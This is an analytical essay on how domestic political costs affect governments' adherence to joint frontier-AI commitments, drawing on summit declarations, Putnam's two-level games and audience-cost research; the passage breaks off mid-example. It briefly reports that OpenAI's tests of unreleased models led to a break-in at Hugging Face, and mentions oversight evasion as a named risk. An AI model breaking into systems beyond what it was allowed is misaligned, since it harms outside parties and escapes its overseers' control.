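# How domestic politics affects whether countries keep joint commitments on frontier AI

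## What governments have jointly promised on frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, most of them in the United States and China. Since November 2023, governments have met repeatedly to discuss how to handle the risks, and most of the meetings have ended with a joint text. Few of those texts are law. The signatories vary, and some governments that signed one declaration refused to sign a later one.

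Whether such promises last depends in part on politics inside each country. A safety rule that does one government no harm may lose another the support of a large industry, and with it money and votes. This difference hardly matters while a promise requires little, but it starts to matter when an AI incident puts governments under pressure or a rule they agreed on turns out to be expensive.

### Commitment, cohesion, shock and fracture

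A *joint commitment* is a promise that several governments make together, whether or not it is legally binding. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is one example. At the summit in Bletchley Park, England, 28 countries and the European Union, including the US and China, resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI.

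*Cohesion* is the degree to which members stay in a joint commitment, carry it out and defend the same position on it. A group can do well on one of these and badly on another. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. All ten members still belonged in July 2026, when they completed their first joint guidance on testing, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It is less clear whether they agree on the network's purpose. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, has described its role partly in terms of American values and countering authoritarian influence, while the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, talks about trust in the technology.

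A *shock* is an event that quickly changes how much members gain or lose by keeping a joint commitment. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests of unreleased models led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the break-in made a participant in a policy dialogue that month more alarmed about the risks inside AI companies. An event like this makes a promise to share information about incidents more valuable to most governments, but more awkward for the government whose companies have incidents to report.

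A *fracture* is a lasting fall in cohesion after a shock. It can be exit, non-compliance, open disagreement or dilution, in which all members stay in but agree to weaken or postpone the commitment. The nearest AI example so far is the series of summits on military AI. About 60 states, including the US, endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at the summits of 2023 and 2024. At the February 2026 summit in Spain, only 35 of the 85 states attending signed the new text, and the US did not, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. Several delegates blamed tension between the US and its European allies. But one summit does not show that the fall in cohesion will last. The 2026 text was also more concrete than the blueprint, so the two counts measure support for different things.

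### What a member must do, and what happens if it does not

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and only once it is in force. The only treaty among the texts covered here is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. It covers AI in general and aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch government's treaty register, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Canada, Japan and Israel, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three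 by member states. Until it is in force, the signatories have no obligation to one another to carry it out.

If the convention enters into force, a state that ignores it will breach international law. Other parties can raise the breach formally, but they cannot fine anyone. Parties also have considerable freedom in how they apply the convention to private companies, which build most frontier systems. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through its own AI legislation. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

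The EU's AI Act, by contrast, applies directly to companies that offer AI systems in the Union, wherever their headquarters are, though the EU postponed parts of it in 2026. Regulators can fine a company that disobeys, and the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's own court. But the EU's legislature can change the rules when enough members find them too expensive.

Political declarations carry no legal penalty, so a government that ignores one risks embarrassment and perhaps the irritation of its partners. Their wording also tends to demand little. The Bletchley commitments are loose enough that only quite drastic action would violate them. Signatories resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate". They also agreed to build "risk-based policies" at home, while recognizing that their approaches might differ with national circumstances.

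The texts of the May 2024 Seoul summit, which the Australian Government republished with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contain more that can be checked. Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They named two kinds of capability that could pose such risks: meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the ability or tendency to evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). According to the UK government, sixteen AI companies made their own Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. A company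 can break one of these commitments without the government of the country it operates in breaking any of its own.

Two broader declarations followed, from summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi a year later. The Paris signatories include 58 states, according to the text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). EU officials treated the Paris declaration as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By 24 February 2026, 91 countries and organizations had joined the New Delhi declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

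The members of a technical network are agencies, and they compare methods. The institutes' first guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep track of a test. An institute that stops contributing loses influence over the methods, but nobody punishes it. This cooperation is easy to maintain, but it gives no institute the power to stop the release of a dangerous model.

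The newest bodies are harder to classify. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026, but it is a forum for discussion, and the General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier, and its tentative seat is Shanghai. Founding an organization is formally a bigger step than issuing a declaration, but participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarize saw few high-level signatories and no clear commitments.

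The main texts and bodies up to August 2026 are these; the Call for Control and the Paris Call followed in the autumn.

| Text or body | Date | Members | Content | Legal force | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the US, UK and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Cooperate to identify frontier risks; build risk-based policies at home | Political declaration | UK government |
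| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 states and the EU, including the US and UK; not China | Support AI safety institutes and link them | Political declaration | Australian Government |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, including the US and UK; not China | Work out thresholds for severe risk before the next summit | Political declaration | Australian Government |
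| Council of Europe Framework Convention | First signatures 5 September 2024 | 21 signatories, including the US and UK; only the EU has ratified | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, not yet in force | Dutch government |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | November 2024; present name since December 2025 | 9 states and the EU, including the US and UK; not China | Share and align methods for testing AI | None; technical cooperation | AISI |
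| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China; not the US or UK | Wider access to AI; open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Political declaration | Prime Minister of Canada |
| Military AI summit, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending states, including the UK; not the US or China | 20 principles, on human responsibility, command, testing and training among others | Political declaration | Asia Financial |
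| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 91 states and organizations, including the US, UK and China | Voluntary platforms for access, skills, science and security | Political declaration | IANS |
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June 2026 | The G7, including the US and UK; not China | Child safety online; talks on incident sharing and supply chains | Political declarations | Tanner and colleagues |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | All 193 UN member states | Exchange of views; first report of a scientific panel | None; a forum | Tanner and colleagues |
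| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 signatories, none of them Western | Cooperation and help with building domestic AI capacity | Founding agreement | Tanner and colleagues |

### More signatures, smaller promises

From Seoul onwards, more governments signed the summit declarations, but the declarations covered less about severe risk. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and at Seoul they planned thresholds. The Paris Statement contains no thresholds and none of the joint proposals ministers had hoped for, though some governments may have worked on thresholds at home. Its signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments from those summits, and devoted most of the text to access, jobs, energy and development.

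The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration, as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The signatories mostly "take note of" voluntary charters, playbooks and platforms, and on security they recognize the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. Both the US and China endorsed the declaration, Fortune reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

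The military summit fits the pattern, since its text was firmer and fewer governments endorsed it. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while adversaries move fast.

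Governments may sign whatever commitments require nothing of them, but a handful of summits can't settle this, because the host and theme changed each time and the US changed presidents between Seoul and Paris. Many governments may also care more about other issues than safety. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

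The network of institutes has moved slightly in the same direction. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government presented the change as a re-focus in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, treated it as one of several such renamings. The change resembles dilution in that membership stayed intact while the focus narrowed. In Seoul, the founders had listed monitoring AI harms and safety incidents among possible joint steps, whereas the 2026 guidance is about test methods. But they had written only that the steps "may include" monitoring, so the narrower focus breaks no promise.

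### Did Britain break a commitment in Paris?

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration, but in February 2025 both Britain and the US declined to sign the Paris Statement. Britain either abandoned the process it had started or rejected a different text without withdrawing from the Bletchley declaration.

The argument that Britain broke with Bletchley by refusing to sign in Paris rests on the continuity between the two summits. They belonged to the same series, and the governments that signed in Paris praised Bletchley by name. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact said Britain risked undercutting its credibility on safe AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. That left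 room for suspicion that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

The British government said it had not signed because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation in writing to a member of the House of Lords and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity (Twycross, 2025).

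Britain's motive for not signing the Paris Statement matters less than what it had promised. At Bletchley it agreed to keep cooperating on frontier risks, at future summits and elsewhere, but it did not promise to sign whatever those summits produced. Most of the Paris Statement covers subjects that Bletchley barely touched, and a government can reject a network of labour market observatories without breaking a promise to study catastrophic risk. Britain's later conduct fits this reading. It stayed in the network of institutes and became its coordinator, and in February 2026 it signed both the New Delhi Declaration and the military AI text.

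By the definition of cohesion used here, Britain stayed in the Bletchley commitment and kept carrying it out, but the common position weakened when Britain and the United States both refused to endorse the summit text. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit against too much regulation and put growth ahead of safety, while Britain complained that the text did too little on security. The Law Gazette concluded that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons". The United States had moved much further than Britain from the 2023 position.

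Refusing to sign a new text counts as leaving an old commitment only if the new text replaces or renews the old one, or if the government also renounces or violates what it promised before. Without such a rule, every country missing from a later list of signatories would seem to have left. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were at Bletchley but are missing from the Paris list, and Nigeria signed in Paris but is missing from the New Delhi list. These absences don't show that any of the five governments abandoned a commitment.

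Britain and the US both endorsed the New Delhi text a year after Paris, but this does not clearly show that the common position recovered. The New Delhi text was less demanding, so the declaration may have changed rather than the two governments' positions.

### Which members matter most

A government can order a safety test or halt a release only if it has authority over the developer. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are Chinese. Mistral AI is French, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain but an American parent company.

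One way to compare these agreements is by their signatories' share of computing power. The US has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel reported by Tanner and colleagues. The 2023 Bletchley signatories hold at least 90% of this capacity. The Paris signatories, with twice as many states but without the US, hold at most 25%, and the 35 states that signed the military text hold at most 10%. The measure is crude, since a company can rent machines abroad and a state can have influence without them. For example, the EU can set conditions for access to its market, and Britain's institute has expertise that other governments want.

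Uruguay could withdraw from the Paris Statement without affecting any frontier system. But if the US stopped honouring a commitment to test models before release, most frontier models would go untested even if every other member kept the commitment.

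## Domestic political cost and how it differs between countries

A government that signs a joint commitment still has to answer to people at home, some of whom may lose by it. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a game that every national leader plays at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with party colleagues, legislators, ministries and interest groups. A leader may lose the deal by disappointing the foreign leaders, or lose office by disappointing people at home.

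### Ratification and the win-set

Putnam divides international negotiation into two stages. First, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. Then the people each negotiator represents decide whether to accept it, which Putnam calls ratification. They can only accept or reject it, because any amendment reopens the negotiation with the other side.

Ratification in this sense includes formal votes, such as the two-thirds majority the US Senate needs to approve a treaty, and any informal decision the agreement depends on. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and labour unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam counts that as a failed ratification. By this definition, even a political declaration on AI needs ratifying. A government that promises to have frontier models tested must either pass a law or persuade developers to hand over their models, and the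 developers can refuse.

A government's *win-set* is the set of international agreements it could get accepted at home. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose they are negotiating over how many days before release a developer must give outside testers access to a model. The legislature in country X will accept any rule of 30 days or more and considers anything shorter pointless. The legislature in country Y will accept up to 60 days. The governments can then settle on any number from 30 to 60. If developers in Y persuade legislators to lower their limit to 40, the range shrinks to 30 to 40, and Y gets a deal closer to what its developers want. If the limit falls to 20, the win-sets no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

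A small win-set is therefore useful in bargaining, up to a point. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set also makes it more likely that a government will sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out.

Putnam gives several reasons why some governments have smaller win-sets than others. People who lose little if there is no agreement are harder to satisfy, so he expects self-sufficient countries such as the US to make fewer agreements and drive harder bargains. He also expects the groups with most at stake to have special influence when costs or benefits are concentrated. A testing rule for frontier models concentrates costs on a handful of companies and spreads the benefits over everybody. On this reasoning, a government with large AI developers should have a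 smaller win-set than one without, even if voters in the two countries want the same thing.

### When a government breaks its word and when it cannot keep it

Putnam distinguishes two ways an agreement can fail. In *voluntary defection*, a government could keep its promise but chooses to break it because it expects to be better off. In *involuntary defection*, it wants to keep the promise but cannot get the necessary approval at home. His example of involuntary defection comes from the trade talks of the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress refused.

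Other members can threaten to retaliate, which can deter a government that is tempted to cheat but has much less effect on one that lacks the legislative votes to comply. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

A country could break an AI commitment involuntarily or voluntarily. If an American president promised mandatory testing and Congress declined to pass a law requiring it, the defection would be involuntary. If the next president abandoned the promise on taking office, the defection would be voluntary, even though a different president had made it.

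Domestic disagreement can make international cooperation easier. At the 1978 summit in Bonn, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, the US president, Jimmy Carter, agreed to free domestic oil prices, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, agreed to pursue growth of 7%. Putnam found that in each country a faction inside the government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but was too weak to get it adopted without the summit. Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so he kept his commitment even though he could have benefited from their concessions without doing so. Putnam chose Bonn because it illustrates his theory so well, so the case shows that such deals are possible but not that they are common.

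Something like the Bonn divisions existed in the US in September 2026. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), leading AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, openly called for stronger safeguards, while President Trump rejected new ones as a constraint that would benefit China. A foreign government asking for stricter testing would have found some allies among the American companies that would have to pay for it. It is unclear whether those executives would still support a rule that delayed their own companies' next models.

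### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis described domestic institutions more exactly. A *veto player* is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Some, such as a president or a second chamber, get this power from the constitution. Others, such as the parties in a coalition, have it because the government would lose its majority without them.

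A country can change a policy only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the present one. Adding a veto player can narrow the range of possible changes but never widen it. If the new player's preferences lie between those of the existing players, the range stays the same, because the new player will accept any change the others all accept. The number of veto players therefore matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Two chambers controlled by the same party may constrain a government less than one difficult coalition partner.

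Veto players make it hard to enter a commitment that requires legislation, and for the same reason hard to repeal the legislation later. They therefore make a binding AI treaty difficult for the US to join. A commitment that a leader makes alone is not protected from reversal in this way. An American president can endorse an AI declaration without asking Congress, and the next president can disown it the same way.

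### The cost of keeping a promise and the cost of breaking it

The *cost of keeping* is the support, money or votes a government loses at home by carrying out the commitment. Developers may lobby against it or fund its opponents. Investment and jobs may move elsewhere. If the governing party dislikes regulation on principle, keeping the commitment annoys its supporters even if no company complains.

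The *audience cost* is the support a government loses at home by breaking a public promise, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments. If audience costs are high, a government may stick to a burdensome rule because abandoning it would look worse. If they are close to zero, they do little to offset the political cost of keeping the rule.

Most research on audience costs is about military threats. James Fearon's 1994 article, which started this research, distinguished two losses a leader suffers by backing down in a crisis. The leader gives up whatever the dispute was about, which would be a loss even if no threat had been made, and also suffers added damage for making a public threat and not carrying it out. Fearon argued that the risk of this added damage makes threats believable. It shows that the leader is serious, and it may also leave the leader unwilling to back down, because doing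 so would now be worse than fighting. Since democratic leaders face voters, he expected democracies to prevail more often in crises.

The theory is hard to test on real crises because sensible leaders avoid making threats that voters would punish them for abandoning, so the cases that would bring the most severe punishment seldom occur. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Respondents read about a president who either stayed out of a foreign crisis from the start or threatened to intervene and then backed down. The country ends up out of the conflict in both versions, so any extra disapproval of the president who backed down is the audience cost. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they were larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

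Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same effect in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons. Leaders prefer vague threats that leave them room to retreat. Voters care more about a policy's results than about whether it matches what the leader said. Voters who care about national honour do so whether or not anyone made an explicit threat. And authoritarian opponents do not reason about democratic politics the way the theory requires. They found no case in which a public that opposed confrontation punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

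These results are compatible. Tomz held the outcome constant to isolate the effect of inconsistency, and found one. In real crises the outcome varies, and voters' opinions of it usually matter far more than their opinions of the leader's consistency. Chaudoin found something similar for international agreements. In his survey experiment on trade, people who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade responded.

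### What a voluntary pledge does to public opinion

The best comparison for an AI declaration is a promise without penalties, such as the Paris Agreement on climate change, which doesn't penalize countries for missing their targets. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) tested whether the agreement could change what Americans want from their government. In late 2018 they asked 2,230 adults to imagine one of two futures. In one, the US had joined the agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25% within ten years. In the other, it had refused to join. Respondents then chose between no new law and a law that would achieve the 25% cut but cost the typical household $32 a month.

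Without a pledge, 64% chose the law, compared with 78% when there was a pledge. A voluntary promise can therefore add 14 percentage points to support for carrying it out, a large effect for a text with no legal force. But in this comparison, the law had a majority either way. Across their experiments, Tingley and Tomz found that a pledge was most likely to turn a minority into a majority when a policy had an intermediate cost. Most people accepted cheap policies even without a pledge and rejected very expensive ones despite it.

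They also found that the size of the pledge matters, because people treat the promised figure as a reference point. An overambitious pledge reduced support for good policies that fell short of it, and a weak pledge made modest policies look sufficient. This is a problem for the loosely worded AI declarations, because a voter who judged a government by them would find almost anything sufficient.

In later experiments, reported in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz tested how foreign governments' criticism of a country for breaking its Paris pledge affects public opinion. The criticism increased American support for compliance, but mainly when the US had done part of what it promised. It made little difference when the US had done everything or nothing. An American government that responded with contrition regained much of the public support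 it had lost, while defiance changed little. Democrats and independents were more receptive to the criticism than Republicans, so a Republican president would have less to fear from it among his own voters.

### Can an AI declaration carry an audience cost?

All of these experiments gave respondents a fact that real voters may never learn. The climate respondents read that their government had made a pledge and whether each option would honour or violate it. Few voters are likely to have heard of the Bletchley Declaration, let alone know what their government promised in it. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press because without one the public has no reliable way to learn that a policy has failed. Even where the press is free, journalists have to consider the matter worth reporting.

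Even voters who know about the promise may be unable to tell whether the government has broken it. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, point out that violations of international law may get little attention at home, and that governments can dispute them to protect their image. Disputing a violation is presumably easier when the declaration contains no dates, figures or tests.

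Britain's refusal to sign the Paris Statement drew criticism from specialists, but there was little sign that ordinary voters minded. The refusal broke no promise, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a government broke a clear one. The American refusal is also weak evidence, because a different president had endorsed the earlier texts. An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home by going back on his own word, but a successor from the opposing party may even gain support by rejecting what his predecessor signed.

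The audience cost of breaking an AI declaration is therefore probably close to zero for now. It could rise if governments promised something specific, such as testing every model above a stated threshold before release, and an incident then drew public attention to a government that had not done so. But much of the anger would be about the incident itself. Voters who want protection from dangerous AI may punish a government that failed to provide it, whether or not it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Snyder and Borghard make a similar argument about national honour.

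### What voters in different countries want

Voters in rich democracies have fairly similar opinions on the pace of AI development. Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, Germany, France, Spain and Canada for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 45.1% and 50.8% of respondents in each country thought AI was advanced enough and development should pause, while between 30.6% and 39.8% wanted work on more powerful models to continue. Each national figure has a margin of error of 2.2 points.

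The poll's timing probably raised these numbers, since it came days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about losing control of AI, and two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. But support for regulation predates both events. Social Europe's article reports a survey from spring 2024 in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the UK. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, which pools results from many surveys, found that support for international governance of AI averaged 61.6% across ten countries.

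The countries differ more on whether to accept falling behind in AI. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026) reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept this in return for safety. In the Politico poll, almost half of 2024 Trump voters thought the US should keep its lead even if that meant taking risks. Trump voters were almost evenly split on a pause, with 44% for it and 40% against. An American government that gives up some of its lead for a joint rule therefore risks offending a large part of its own base.

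Other American polls suggest that regulation would win votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a survey in which 41% worried that federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% that it would go too far. In a Harvard poll covered by MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred governance by multinational bodies and public-private partnerships, so people can evidently want both dominance and shared governance, at least until a rule forces them to choose.

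People who favour regulation in a survey may also change their minds once they see its downsides. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), based on a 34-country poll, found broad support for international cooperation, but much less when it brings people no direct benefit. In the 2024 survey, demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when respondents read that job losses would bring firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when they read that AI would also create jobs. An AI rule could therefore become unpopular if voters associate it with lost jobs, even in a country where they supported the general idea.

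It is also unclear how many people would base their vote on the issue. GZERO Media (2026) reported another Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. But a concern about the next five years may not decide how people vote in an upcoming election, while companies whose products depend on a rule follow it constantly.

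### Industry, growth and lobbying

The countries differ much more in what their industries have at stake. In the US, AI spending has become a visible part of economic growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former adviser to President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. The figure exaggerates the country's dependence on AI, because the category includes ordinary computers and software and the US imports much of the hardware. Still, no president would want to be responsible for a sharp fall in that investment.

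American developers and investors can also influence elections directly. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a fundraising network with more than $100 million in pledges, to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Industry had already shown its influence in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024 after large technology companies opposed it. Social Europe reports that two years later he told state authorities to develop new safety proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models. Keeping commitments can evidently become politically easier, as well as harder, within a couple of years.

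Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hopes for more American investment, so it could suffer if a strict rule annoyed the US government, even if Britain's own companies did not object. France has Mistral, which Magyar Nemzet describes as the one serious exception to the EU's lack of frontier developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Germany took this position without having a company of the standing Mistral has today, which suggests that a government may protect an industry it hopes to have.

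Japan has no leading frontier developer, but SoftBank, a prominent Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so a rule that hurt American developers would also hurt SoftBank. Japan's 2025 AI law sets no penalties for companies. Canada's best-known developer, Cohere, does not compete at the frontier, so a limit on frontier models would do Canada little direct harm. Pressure from the United States, its largest trading partner, might matter more.

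Lobbying expenditure in these countries can't be compared directly because their disclosure rules differ. American companies must report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby for clients and does not record their spending, and Canada's register records meetings but not spending. A comparison of published totals would make the US look worse partly because it discloses more.

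### Who can block an AI commitment

The US has the highest formal barrier. Thirty-four senators can stop a treaty, and an ordinary law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. British governments have much more freedom. They must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can delay ratification, but this is rarely a problem for a government with a majority. The Canadian government can ratify a treaty without any parliamentary vote, but it needs legislation to change Canadian law and the provinces' cooperation on matters under their control.

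Japan's parliament must approve treaties, but the lower house's decision stands if the upper house disagrees. French and German governments need parliamentary approval for treaties that require changes to legislation, and the German government also needs the support of its coalition partners. For AI, however, much of the relevant law comes from the EU. France cannot veto an ordinary EU law by itself, because member states decide by qualified majority, but it can look for allies and demand changes. The European Commission has conflicting aims. According to Magyar Nemzet, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was open in September 2026 to calls for limits on AI development, after the EU had put billions into supercomputers to catch up with the US and China.

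The table below compares the seven countries on one possible commitment, a rule that outside testers must examine every frontier model before it is released and may delay its release. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measurement.

| Country | What the rule could cost at home | Public opinion | Who could block it | Likely cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers; AI investment; a governing party hostile to new restrictions | 74% want a bipartisan regulator (MediaPost); Trump voters split on a pause (Irtafax) | 34 senators for a treaty; Congress or the president for a law | High |
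| China | Several leading developers; the aim of catching up with the US | No comparable poll | The party leadership; formally, the legislature's standing committee | Unknown |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind; relations with Washington | 53% would accept falling behind (Magyar Nemzet) | The House of Commons can delay a treaty; Parliament for a law | Medium |
| France | Mistral and hopes of catching up | 45–51% favour a pause across the six countries polled (Irtafax) | Parliament; EU institutions | Medium |
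| Germany | Industrial users of AI; hopes of catching up | As for France | Parliament and coalition partners; EU institutions | Low to medium |
| Japan | SoftBank's investment in OpenAI; a policy of light regulation | Included in the 15-country survey on concern about AI (GZERO Media) | Parliament, with the lower house prevailing on treaties | Low to medium |
| Canada | Little direct cost; relations with Washington | 53% would accept falling behind (Magyar Nemzet) | Parliament for a law; provinces in their own fields | Low |

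The Chinese row has the weakest evidence, which is a serious gap given China's importance. Neither Public First poll included China. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) asked about China but did not survey people there. Across 12 mostly middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35% for the US and 34% for the EU. This suggests that China has some reputation abroad to protect, but it doesn't show how much a testing rule would hurt its government politically at home.

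A one-party state still has domestic politics. Putnam insists that ratification need not be democratic, and notes that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. Chinese ministries, local governments, the armed forces and large technology companies may disagree about AI rules, but mostly out of public view. Chinese leaders may also face audience costs if party elites or nationalist citizens object to a leader who appears to give way to foreigners. In that case, these groups might punish compliance more than defection. Social Europe reports that Chinese officials presented a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of frontier AI as an American attempt to contain China, which would make it awkward to accept a similar proposal later.

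### Cost dispersion

*Cost dispersion* is how unequally the cost of keeping a commitment is spread among its members. Suppose each government's cost could be scored from 0 to 10. In one group of four governments, each has a cost of 3. In another group of four, one government has a cost of 9 and the others have a cost of 1. Both groups average 3, but only the second has a member under serious pressure to leave.

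A simple measure of dispersion is the standard deviation of the costs divided by their average. For the first group this is 0. For the second, the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the measure is about 1.15. Dividing by the average makes it possible to compare commitments with low and high average costs, but the result can mislead when all the costs are tiny. If a commitment has almost no cost for one government and none for the others, the measure is high even though the practical risk is small.

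The same governments can have low dispersion in political cost on one commitment and high dispersion on another. Comparing test methods has a low political cost in each of the seven countries. A rule that could delay the release of a model has a high political cost in the US and a very low one in Canada, even though Americans and Canadians hold similar opinions about a pause. Most of the difference comes from where the companies are, the governing party's views, and the institutions a rule has to pass through.

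Nobody can calculate a reliable figure for these seven countries, because political costs have no common unit and China's is unknown. If the Chinese government could impose a testing rule on its companies at little political cost, the US would be the only member with a high cost. Otherwise, the US and China would both have high costs, and their governments have authority over most of the leading developers.

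## Why unequal costs can undo a commitment

The argument that cost dispersion endangers a joint commitment has three premises:

1. Keeping the commitment costs some members more at home than others.
2. A shock raises the cost of keeping.
3. Staying is worth less to each member when others leave.

If all three are true, the commitment first stops being worth keeping for the member with the highest cost. When that member leaves, staying becomes less worthwhile for the rest, so the member with the next-highest cost may leave too, and so on. A member can also leave in practice by remaining in the commitment on paper but no longer complying. Whether others follow depends on how close they already were to leaving.

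### An illustration with five members

The numbers in this example are invented. Five governments belong to a joint commitment. Staying is worth one point to each government for every member still in, including itself, so it is worth 5 points while all five are in. A government stays if the cost of keeping the commitment is no higher than the value of staying.

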